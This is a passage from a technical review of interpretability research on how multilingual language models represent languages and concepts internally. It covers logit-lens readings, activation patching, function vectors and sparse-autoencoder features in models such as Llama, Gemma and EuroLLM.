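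| Model | Training text | Middle layers, Japanese answer | Middle layers, French or Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | Both, with English generally higher |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mainly Japanese | English for French, Japanese for Chinese |

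The pattern therefore does not require English. The LLM-jp results are also evidence against a completely neutral middle stage, since the reading depends on the language of the answer. Either the vector must already contain some information about the target language, or the model must use a different intermediate language for each target.

Zhong and colleagues also asked, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. The right answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, as in American schools, before the later layers corrected it. In Swallow the wrong month appeared at only one layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. April and September are different concepts, so the error involves more than which word lies closest. But a shared concept space would contain the same American association if the model had learned about schools mainly from English text.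 The example shows a bias in knowledge, which could arise whether or not the model translates into English.

Another experiment used 30 pairs of English and Japanese words to measure how Swallow's vectors changed between layer 26, where English was strong, and the final layer. Adding the average change to the vectors at layer 26 switched the top tokens from English to Japanese, and the largest changes were in a few dimensions. The layers after 26 therefore seem to make much the same adjustment for many words. This is consistent with a separation between meaning and language, but the vectors at layer 26 could represent either language-neutral concepts or English words.

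### Shared meaning that the lens cannot read

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models bring different languages, and other kinds of input such as code and images, into one space arranged by meaning. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a hub in the brain combines what people know from different senses. One of their tests avoids the vocabulary altogether. It asks whether a sentence's vector is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language:

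$$\text{sim}(h_{sentence}, h_{translation}) > \text{sim}(h_{sentence}, h_{unrelated})$$

One study ran 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences through Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 (trained mostly on Chinese) and BLOOM (trained on a more even mix of languages). In all four models, translations had more similar internal representations than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. This is a fairly easy test, since two sentences on the same topic might pass without having the same meaning.

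The lens results varied by model. On Chinese Wikipedia text, Llama 3's vectors were closer to the English next word than to the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. For Baichuan-2, the lens gave Chinese readings on English text. BLOOM's middle layers had no clear leading language, and their top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

In BLOOM, translations had similar vectors, which suggests that its languages share some representations, but the lens did not decode those vectors into any language. Shared representations can evidently exist without being readable as English or any other language, so finding English with the lens is a poor measure of how much a model shares across languages.

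English words also appear in the middle layers when the input is not a human language. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers favoured "and", as if continuing an English sentence. In LLaVA, which processes images and text, a patch of plain colour was at some layers closest to the English name of that colour more than 20 per cent of the time. It seems more natural to say that the patch lies near words with the same meaning than that the model translates it into English before processing it.

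Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 to test whether the shared space affects its output. They subtracted the model's vector for "Bad" from its vector for "Good" and added the difference to a middle layer while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. English words changed the sentiment about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones did. A shared space would produce this result, but an English pivot could too.

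### Content words, function words and English steering

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred view. They had four models write whole sentences rather than single words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the closest English equivalent of each word among the tokens found with the lens and score the match from 1 to 5. A word counted as routed through English if it scored at least 4, meaning a close synonym.

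In Mandarin, Gemma-2-27B routed 71 per cent of words through English, Mixtral-8x22B 69 per cent, Llama-3.1-70B 55 per cent and Aya-23-35B 41 per cent. Gemma officially supports only English and Aya covers 23 languages, so the highest and lowest shares fit the idea that training on more languages reduces routing.

Nouns and verbs went through English most often. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, English words for water, lake and sun appeared inside the model before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English word appeared before "du" or "le". Prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely went through English in either Llama or Aya.

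This fits poorly with the simplest version of the English pivot, in which a model composes a sentence in English and then translates it. Such a model would presumably produce English function words as well. The model could instead choose the content first and leave the grammar to later layers, since the form of a French article, for instance, depends on the gender of the French noun. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because "du" has no single English equivalent for a judge to find.

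The percentages are rough. A word counts if there is just one good match among the decoded words, and when the output is Dutch, a reading such as "water" could be either English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues mark the share of such identical words separately and checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

Their other main evidence comes from steering. They added one vector for a topic and another for the output language:

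$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, v$$

Here v is the difference between the average vectors for two sets of sentences, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate, and γ sets the strength. An attempt succeeded if the output contained the target word and didn't break down into stuttering. Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those made from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were universal, vectors from every language should have worked about equally well.

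That conclusion doesn't follow if the English vectors were just less noisy. Llama's tokenizer splits the English target words into 1.39 tokens on average, compared with 1.80 for Mandarin and just over 2 for French, German and Dutch. The English words also appear far more often in the model's training data. Either difference could make an English vector a better estimate of a shared concept. Topic vectors from different languages were in fact very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

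Schut and colleagues also blended the vectors for the same question in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer shifted, with a bias toward English. These results are easiest to explain if each vector contains a shared fact plus a separable language component. Schut and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from those of Wendler and colleagues partly because of the tasks, since a prompt with one right answer differs from open-ended writing.

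### The same lens on newer models

English readings also appear in models other than Llama 2, though broader training weakens them. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that when Llama 3.1-8B translated from English to Chinese, English was the strongest language until close to the output. In Aya-23-8B, English was still the strongest, but several languages appeared at layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

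English was the source language of that example, so some of the English could have come straight from the prompt. Across 54 translation tasks, however, the output language influenced the readings more than the input language did. For 12 of 13 languages, the result changed significantly when that language was the output, compared with 7 when it was the input.

*OpenSeal* (2026), which describes an open model for Southeast Asian languages, followed two 7-billion-parameter versions through training. On Chinese cloze prompts, both showed English around layer 24 at successive checkpoints and shifted towards Chinese in deeper layers. English was generally weaker in the version trained on multilingual data than in the one trained only on parallel data (texts paired with their translations).

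Models that write out their reasoning before answering also differ in which languages appear at each layer. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Qwen-3 turned towards English at an earlier layer than Swallow or CAT-Thinking. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the final few layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages. The comparison can't separate Japanese from Chinese because the two share many characters. *LinguaMap* (2026) tries to reduce this kind of ambiguity by assembling tokens into whole words before identifying their language.

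Qian and Scherrer found English function words, which are not translations of the answer. On prompts for translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of these words rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. The model seems to have favoured English text in general, unlike Llama 2 when it produced "flower". On prompts for Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 10 per cent until layer 23 and then rose quickly. Qian and Scherrer interpret the middle-layer signal as a default to English and well-resourced languages in Latin script, which the model later overrides.

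### Other probes find less English

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether the result depends on the lens. They compared the raw lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model on the same vectors, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The mixture model does not use the vocabulary. It represents the vectors from each language's text as a cloud of points and estimates which cloud a new vector most probably belongs to.

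On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the raw lens gave much more English than the other methods. The gap was especially clear in Llama 3.1 between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, where the raw lens still showed a lot of English while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question.

The raw lens is inherently biased towards the language whose words lie closest, usually English. The tuned lens is biased towards the eventual output. The mixture model may be biased towards the input, because it learned its clouds from text in each language. Bayazit and colleagues have no independent measure of the model's internal language and say they can't determine which method is right.

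The amount of English in a reading depends on both the model and the probe. On translation prompts where English was neither the source nor the target, the raw lens still showed more English in Llama 2 than in Aya-23, and the least in Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model. Further training to follow instructions made little difference, although much of that training is in English.

### What would reveal a real English pivot

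More English readings won't settle the matter. Experiments would have to target something that only an English word would lose or supply.

One such test uses English words with two meanings. French "rive" and "banque" can both be translated as "bank", but Chinese has separate words for a riverbank and a financial bank. If the middle layers reduced each French word to English "bank", the model should sometimes confuse the two when translating into Chinese. Frequent confusion would be good evidence that the model uses English as a pivot, while correct translations would be weaker evidence against it, because later layers can still use attention to get information from the French word.

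A researcher could also remove the part of the vector that is specific to English words, the e in the invented example above, and check whether the model can still translate from French to Chinese. It would be difficult to remove the English part without damaging the meaning.

A third approach uses activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another. The researcher could average a concept's vectors from one layer across several languages other than English, then insert the average into a run on a new prompt. If the model needs an English word at that layer, the average should work worse than a vector from an English prompt.

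## Moving activations between prompts in different languages

The logit lens shows which word a middle-layer vector lies closest to, but not what the rest of the model does with the vector. Activation patching tests this by copying the vector into a run on a different prompt and observing how the answer changes. If a vector from a German word can produce the right Chinese answer, the later layers must be using information in it that doesn't depend on German.

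In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to word translation and concluded that several open models represent concepts independently of language.

### One patch, step by step

Their main model was Llama 2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. Each trial uses two prompts, a donor that supplies a vector and a recipient that receives it. For example:

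1. The donor prompt gives five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for "book" and an opening quotation mark where the Italian should go. The researchers run it and save the residual-stream vector at the last token after layer j.
2. The recipient prompt has the same format, but it asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon".
3. The researchers run the recipient prompt and, after layer j, replace its last-token vector with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual.
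4. They read off the probabilities of four answers: "book" in Italian, "book" in Chinese, "lemon" in Italian and "lemon" in Chinese.

In symbols, the replacement is:

$$h^{(j)}_{last}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{last}(\text{donor})$$

Dumas and colleagues repeated this at each layer for 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts. They counted all of a concept's synonyms in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, as words for that concept, and left out pairs of concepts whose words could begin with the same token.

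| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the copied vector changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied vector contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The French word for "lemon" is still in the recipient prompt, so later layers can get the concept from there through attention. The model then correctly translates "lemon" into Italian, although it was supposed to translate it into Chinese.

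In the early layers, a patch with no effect could mean either that the two vectors are alike or that the model does not use them. As a check, Dumas and colleagues took donor vectors from prompts in the same format but with random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching these in at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce accuracy. At that depth, the last-token vector seems to do little more than mark where a translation should go.

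Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B gave the recipient's word in the donor's language less often, which suggests that they compute the language and the concept at more similar depths. The order of the two may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in a study of how multilingual models recall facts.

### Changing the concept but not the language

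One of the four answers, "book" in Chinese, did not appear in this experiment. The output language reaches the last token before the concept does, so any patch late enough to transfer the concept "book" also transfers Italian as the output language.

Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated. That token seems to collect the concept over several layers, so they replaced the French word's vector with the German word's at layer j and every later layer. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability. When it began later, the model answered "lemon" again, because the prompt's last token had already received that concept.

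This resembles Anthropic's operand swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it needs no dictionary of features. It also leaves open whether the vector represents a book in a form common to all languages or represents the German word specifically, which the model would then translate into Chinese through a separate mechanism.

### Why an average can separate the two explanations

On the first explanation, the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

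$$z_{word} = z_{concept} + z_{language}$$

Averaging the vectors for "book" from k languages then leaves the concept part unchanged:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{word,i} = z_{concept} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{language,i}$$

If the second explanation is right, the concept and the language are entangled, so there is no common part for the average to preserve. The average would mix five different things, and a mechanism for translating German into Chinese should work poorly on it.

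Dumas and colleagues averaged vectors from five donor prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The recipient prompt again asked for a translation from French into Chinese. The probability of the right Chinese word rose. It also rose in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not produce this gain, so the gain came from combining languages rather than just from averaging more prompts.

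The gain makes sense if the language parts are largely unrelated. The average of five language parts of equal length, all at right angles to each other, is only 1/√5 (about 45 per cent) as long as each part. The concept part keeps its full length, so it stands out more.

The averages also worked for longer answers. Dumas and colleagues inserted them into prompts that asked for a dictionary definition, and a separate model scored how similar each generated definition was to BabelNet's. The generated definitions scored about as well as those the original model wrote when prompted with the word itself, or slightly better.

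### How far the inference holds

The result is strong evidence against complete entanglement, but the list of donor languages weakens it. Chinese was one of the five input languages and also the language of the answer, so the average included the vector of the word the model had to produce. Even if the five vectors were orthogonal and equal in length, their average would have a cosine of 0.45 with the Chinese one, which might be enough for later layers to recover the Chinese word.

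Other explanations also predict that the average will work:

| What the middle layers contain | What the five vectors share | Expected effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A concept part and a separate language part | The concept | No loss, perhaps a gain |
| Unrelated vectors for each language | Nothing | A large loss, unless the answer's own language is included |
| Similar but distinct vectors for each language | Most of their direction | Little loss, perhaps a gain |
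| An English translation of each word | The English word | No loss, perhaps a gain |

The third possibility is a matter of degree, and Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages could be entangled in subtler ways than they tested. The fourth is that the model pivots through English. If Llama 2 had already turned all five words into English "book", averaging the vectors would preserve "book" very well. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors share something usable, but not that what they share is independent of English.

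### When the shared space appears during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) later made the test stricter in *When Meanings Meet* by leaving English and both of the recipient prompt's languages out of the average. For a recipient prompt from French into English, for example, the donors were 42 language pairs drawn from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese.

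They applied the test to 26 checkpoints (versions saved at successive points in training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for mainly European languages that was trained on 4 trillion tokens in total. The test words were 256 pairs of nouns from a set with human translations. An answer counted only if the whole word was right, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

| Donor prompts | Purpose | Accuracy |
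|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline: ordinary translation of the same word | Higher for languages with more training text |
| Average over other languages, without English | Test for a shared concept | For most language pairs, similar to the baseline or better |
| English words copied into English | Test whether an English vector works better | Best at first for English answers; for Chinese and Russian answers, no better than the average |
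| Same two languages as the recipient | Show the effect of patching itself | Similar to the baseline or lower |

The average matched or beat the baseline at most checkpoints, including early ones. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts arise early in training and that separate concepts for each language do not form long before them. The evidence is weaker for the very beginning of training. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, and many of the earliest answers were gibberish, so matching such a poor baseline means little.

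Prompts containing the English word were not the best donors, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that the model pivots through English. If the model needed an English word's vector to produce a Chinese or Russian word, those prompts should have worked best. However, the donor vectors came from layer 10 onwards, and the model could have translated a Finnish or Polish word into English before then.

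Some languages fit the shared space better than others. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less when it was in Chinese and least when it was in Russian. This order matches how much training text the model had in each language. The language of the recipient's input word mattered much less, but this is partly an artifact of the test, since the patch overwrites that word. Neither Swahili nor Cantonese was in the training data. Accuracy fluctuated considerably with Swahili, but the model translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

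In the last tenth of training, ordinary translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The developers had switched from translated texts paired mainly with English to texts aligned across many languages, and Körner and colleagues suggest the switch helped. But the share of high-quality text also rose from 9 to 34 per cent at the same point, so either change could be responsible.

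They repeated the test on two larger models with English answers. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on text in 1,811 languages, the average already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. The average also worked in OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on a nominally English collection that probably contains some text in other languages. In OLMo-2, the English donor generally worked better than the average, and accuracy with the average grew during training. A model can evidently develop some shared concepts from very little multilingual text, but these concepts seem to take longer to form.

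### Gains that are changes in behaviour

Higher accuracy after patching does not necessarily mean the model represents the concept better. Körner and colleagues had native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian examine EuroLLM's answers, and the speakers found that some of the gains had other causes.

In some cases, patching changed the translation of a word with two meanings. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching changed the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney", the correct answer in the test set. Similarly, the translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Other languages usually have separate words for such meanings, so an average over those languages favours the meaning they share. The model could already translate both senses, and the patch only changed which one it produced.

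The other cause was that EuroLLM often copied a French word that is spelled like an English one, such as "tour", where the right answer was "tower". Patching made this less likely. In both cases the average carried a usable meaning, so these examples support a shared representation. But they are poor evidence that patching improves translation, and similar effects may have contributed to the gain that Dumas and colleagues found. Körner and colleagues give examples of both effects but do not estimate how much of the total gain these effects explain.

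Wrong answers were more often related to the expected word, such as "dress" for "skirt", than completely unrelated to it. The averages therefore seem to contain part of a concept's meaning even when the model can't produce the exact word. The method was less reliable for rare words. With French and Spanish inputs, patching made the translations of the least common words worse.

### Attention heads that serve many language pairs

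If languages share concepts, the same parts of a model might move those concepts between tokens for many language pairs. Each attention layer has multiple heads, which work in parallel and move different information. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter most for translation in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. An interlingua is an intermediate representation between the source and target languages.

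They compared how probable a correct translation is after its own source sentence and after an unrelated one:

$$M = \log P(\text{translation} \mid \text{own source}) - \log P(\text{translation} \mid \text{other source})$$

A head's effect is the change in M when its output switches from its value with the unrelated source to its value with the right one. Measuring this exactly would require a separate run for every head and example, so Brinton and colleagues estimated it from gradients, which show how sensitive M is to small changes in each head's output. They covered all 56 directions between eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Hebrew and Turkish, with 100 examples for each.

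In the main control, the sentence being scored was not a translation of either source. The mean effect of a head in real translation was 3.0 times as large as in this control for Llama and 2.5 times as large for Aya. For the ten strongest heads, the ratios were 5.2 and 4.3, so the heads respond to the match between a source and its translation and don't just make fluent text more probable.

Nine of Llama's ten strongest translation heads ranked among the top 30 in all 56 translation directions, and so did seven of Aya's ten. A head that favoured correct translations in one direction nearly always did so in the others, although Hindi and Hebrew differed more from the rest. This is good evidence that the models reuse the same heads across languages, but weaker evidence for shared concepts, because the same head could move a French-specific vector in one sentence and a Hindi-specific one in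 another.

Brinton and colleagues then disabled the ten heads that most favoured correct translations into each language, by fixing their outputs at their average values. Translation quality fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads from the same layers. Performance on multiple-choice questions in a single language also fell more than with random heads, which suggests that the model doesn't use these heads only for translation.

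A test of grammar gives this second claim less support. Disabling the translation heads weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages, and Brinton and colleagues treat that consistency as evidence. But disabling random heads had an effect of about the same size and weakened the preference in seven of the eight languages. The heads that work against correct translations provide better evidence, since disabling them strengthened the preference in every language, while disabling random heads had mixed effects.

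### Whether each language pair needs its own mechanism

Entangled concepts would require a separate translation mechanism for each pair of languages. Brinton and colleagues looked for signs of this in BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Each language's average score as a source and as a target accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between pairs in Llama and 88 per cent in Aya, so little of the variation was specific to particular pairs. This does not rule out separate mechanisms, because they might also work best for pairs in which the model handles both languages well.

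Their training experiment is harder to explain with separate mechanisms. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B on mostly Xhosa text with no paired translations. Its BLEU score from Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8, almost the same as the 24.9 it reached after training on paired Xhosa and English sentences. TinyAya-3B gained about three-quarters as much from unpaired text as from paired. Better knowledge of Xhosa alone was evidently enough to improve translation, as expected if the model connects each language to a common representation.

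### Carrying the task itself to other languages

A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as translating or finding antonyms. Todd and colleagues introduced the technique in 2023. It starts from prompts that show a few solved examples and from corrupted copies in which the answers are shuffled. Researchers patch each head's average output from the good prompts into the corrupted ones, keep the set A of heads that do most to restore the right answer, and add up those heads' average outputs:

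$$v_{task} = \sum_{head\, \in\, A} \bar{a}_{head}$$

Adding a function vector to a model's residual stream can make the model perform the vector's task without any examples. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for translating English words into French, German or Spanish, using Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. They tested each vector on 120 other English words and looked at the correct translations in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

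Every vector moved the correct words up the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten languages. Of the ten most important heads for each target language, eight were the same for every target language in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream made translations rank lower in several languages, while accuracy on other benchmarks changed by no more than three percentage points.

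Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word can rise in rank from 10,000th to 5,000th and still be far from the answer. The gains in probability were also very uneven. For the English word "password", one intervention in Llama raised the probability of Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points but raised that of the Chinese and Czech words by about half a point or less. The vector seems to represent something like "give this word in another language" and to leave the choice of language largely open. Since every test word was in English, the results do not show whether the same vector would help translate from Hindi into Arabic.

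Translation is an unusual case because it always involves two languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that function vectors for recognising emotions also transfer between languages, though they do not fully replace solved examples in the prompt.

### From single words to sentences

Most of this evidence comes from single words, usually nouns, in short, repetitive prompts. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from 200 picturable words. They did not test words that lack a close equivalent in many languages, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The first version of the work, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), limited its conclusion to how Llama 2 handles translation prompts like those in the study.

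Sentences are harder to study because no single token contains the whole answer. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) therefore patched activations at the point in the translation where good and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions. They corrupted the examples by using either correct translations in the wrong languages or sentences in the right language with unrelated meanings.

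The two versions identified mostly different heads, with an overlap of only 0.13 (measured like feature overlap) between the top 5 per cent for language and the top 5 per cent for meaning. Adding the average outputs of about 1 per cent of heads from each group made Gemma 3 12B translate nearly as well without instructions as with them. Vectors for meaning also worked in other translation directions with little loss. These results extend the separation of language and meaning to sentences, but all 20 directions had English as the source or target.

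Qian and Scherrer added a control to test whether a patch carries the meaning of a particular sentence. They copied last-token vectors from successful translations into failing ones, using either the same sentence or an unrelated one as the donor. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, both donors were equally good at switching the output to English. Their effects began to differ at layer 17. When both translations had the same target language, the same-sentence donor raised the output's chrF++ score, which measures similarity to a reference translation, by 1.8 points, while the unrelated donor lowered the score by 2.4.

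The difference was much larger on a reading test. When the donor vector came from the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With an unrelated donor, accuracy stayed near chance. But the answers were the letters A to D, so the vector could have carried only the chosen letter, not the meaning of the passage.

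In these experiments, the final choice among languages other than English appeared around layer 24, after content had begun to transfer. In Llama 2, by contrast, the output language came before the concept. The layers at which a patch works therefore depend on the model and task, and multilingual models don't all follow the same sequence.

Even a successful patch doesn't show what form the shared representation takes. The vector for "book" contains everything the model has computed at that token, including meaning, grammar, context and position. The model could represent the concept with one feature that is active in every language, or with many features, only some of which are shared by any two languages. Copying the whole vector would give the same result in either case, so distinguishing the two possibilities requires a feature dictionary and interventions on individual features.

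## Counting language-specific and shared features in Gemma and Llama

Sorting a dictionary's features by language requires a rule for deciding whether each feature is specific to one language or shared by several. Two studies of Gemma and Llama use different rules, one based on how strongly a feature responds and the other on how often, so they can label the same feature differently.

### Scoring features by strength

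Deng and colleagues used public dictionaries for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took their text from Flores-200, a collection of English sentences with translations into 200 languages, and kept ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each sentence has the same content in all ten languages, so a feature that is much more active on the Thai version probably responds to Thai and not to the topic.

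The monolinguality score ν of a feature s for a language L is its average activation on that language minus its average on the others:

$$\mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{x \in D_L} f_s(x)$$

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

Here f_s(x) is the feature's activation on the vector x, D_L is the set of vectors from text in language L, and K is the number of languages. A feature that averages 8 on Thai and 0.5 on every other language scores 7.5 for Thai.

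Deng and colleagues calculated the score on 100 sentences per language and ranked the features. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, and in some a second also stood out. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, feature 13788 was very active on Chinese and barely active on the other languages.

A ranking always has a top feature, however, so the result depends on what the top scores are compared with. Deng and colleagues compared them with a randomly chosen feature, which is easy to beat because most features in a sparse dictionary are nearly always inactive. A harder test would be to shuffle the language labels and see how high the best score is by chance. Sometimes the number of features is a design choice. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) selects three language features per model for its method of steering Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

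The features found in this way respond partly to the language of the surrounding text, not only to individual words. Deng and colleagues took Spanish sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its French or Korean equivalent. The Spanish feature was more active on the foreign noun in these sentences than when the noun stood alone, while the French or Korean feature was less active. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

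### What happens when the top features are removed

To test whether these features matter to the model, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

The vector d̂ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The method removes everything along this direction, even on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it could easily have damaged the model's performance in other languages too.

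For the most part, removing a language's top two features raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, much more in that language than in the others. The effect varied a lot from layer to layer. Deng and colleagues left English out of these tests because English, as the models' main language, often behaves differently.

In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features raised the French loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. Each feature may partly compensate for the other's removal, in which case a test that removes only one will underestimate their importance. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate ones.

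The French results also show a weakness of the ranking. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing the French features had a large effect on Spanish in some of these layers. A feature shared by French and Spanish can evidently rank as specific to French, because averaging over nine other languages hides its overlap with one closely related language.

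Deng and colleagues also used the features to decide where to steer, adding a steering vector only to tokens on which the top two features of the original language were active. When the task was to continue a text in another language, this method succeeded more often than ordinary steering in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. The two methods weren't quite matched, since the new one changed three layers and ordinary steering changed one, but ordinary steering got worse when applied to more layers.

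### Scoring features by frequency

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues measured how often each feature is active and ignored how strongly it activates. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. The dictionaries decompose the output of each layer's MLP, not the residual stream, and contain 131,072 features per layer, or about 2.1 million in total. The text covered 15 languages, with 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each.

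For each feature, let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which it is active. Dividing each p_k by their sum gives shares q_k that add up to 1, and the entropy of these shares measures how widely the feature is spread:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j} \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

With five languages, a feature that is active on 20 per cent of the tokens in each has five equal shares of 0.2, so its entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.61, the highest possible value. A feature that is active on 20 per cent of French tokens and no tokens in the other four languages has one share of 1 and four of 0, so its entropy is 0.

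Even infrequent activity in other languages raises the entropy considerably. A feature that is active on 30 per cent of French tokens and 3 per cent of tokens in each of the other four languages could naturally be called a French feature, but its entropy is 0.99, more than half the maximum.

Andrylie and colleagues use entropy to measure how language-specific a feature is, but they assign the labels with cut-offs. A feature has to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples in at least one language. It then belongs to every language in which its frequency is at least half its highest frequency. If there is only one, the feature is language-specific; otherwise it is shared.

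The invented features below show how far the two methods can disagree. The first three are active in at least 98 per cent of examples in each language where they occur.

| Activity on French | Activity on each of four other languages | ν for French | Entropy | Label from the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tokens, strength 10 | 20% of tokens, strength 10 | 0 | 1.61 | Shared by five |
| 20% of tokens, strength 10 | None | 2 | 0 | French-specific |
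| 30% of tokens, strength 50 | 20% of tokens, strength 50 | 5 | 1.59 | Shared by five |
| 1% of tokens, strength 40 | None | 0.4 | 0 | None, because it is too rare |

The feature in the third row is active in all five languages, yet it has the highest monolinguality score because its activations are large. The feature in the last row could represent the French word for "volcano". It is active only in French, but it has a low monolinguality score and the cut-offs exclude it.

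### What the counts from Llama 3.2 contain

Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones, together about one in 2,000 of the features in the dictionaries. The rest did not meet the frequency requirements. A feature for an ordinary concept was very unlikely to meet them, since few concepts occur in 98 per cent of examples. So 503 is the number of very frequent features that several languages share, not the number of shared concepts.

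An automated procedure labelled the language-specific features from the texts on which they were most active. Many of the labels describe grammar, such as word endings, function words and punctuation. The labels predicted where a feature would be active with a median accuracy of about 75 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Features were assigned to languages by how often they were active, but some were most strongly active on a different language. One "Turkish" feature, for example, responded most strongly to verb endings in Romance languages, and one "Japanese" feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

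Two languages' sets of shared features generally overlap more when the languages are closely related. English was closest to German, the Romance languages were close to one another, and so were Russian and Bulgarian. One would expect this if many of these features represent grammar or common word parts.

Suppressing a language's own features mostly raised perplexity (another measure of poor prediction) in that language, though English was again an exception. On XWinograd, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to, the damage spread much further across languages. Suppressing the Japanese features in every layer reduced accuracy in English from 81 to 52 per cent, which is close to chance. Suppressing the features of four of the other five languages tested had similarly broad effects, while suppressing the French features changed little. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed features only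 in layers 3 to 13, accuracy changed much less. Some features active mainly on one language may therefore affect the model's performance in others, or the intervention may have damaged the first or last layers more generally.

Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages raised perplexity in every language. At the strongest setting, the increases ranged from about 10 per cent for English and French to about 26 per cent for Turkish and Bulgarian, although Andrylie and colleagues describe the effect as even.

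### Where in the model sharing is highest

In Llama 3.2 1B, language-specific features and features shared by 2 to 8 languages were most common in the middle to late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were most common in the early to middle layers.

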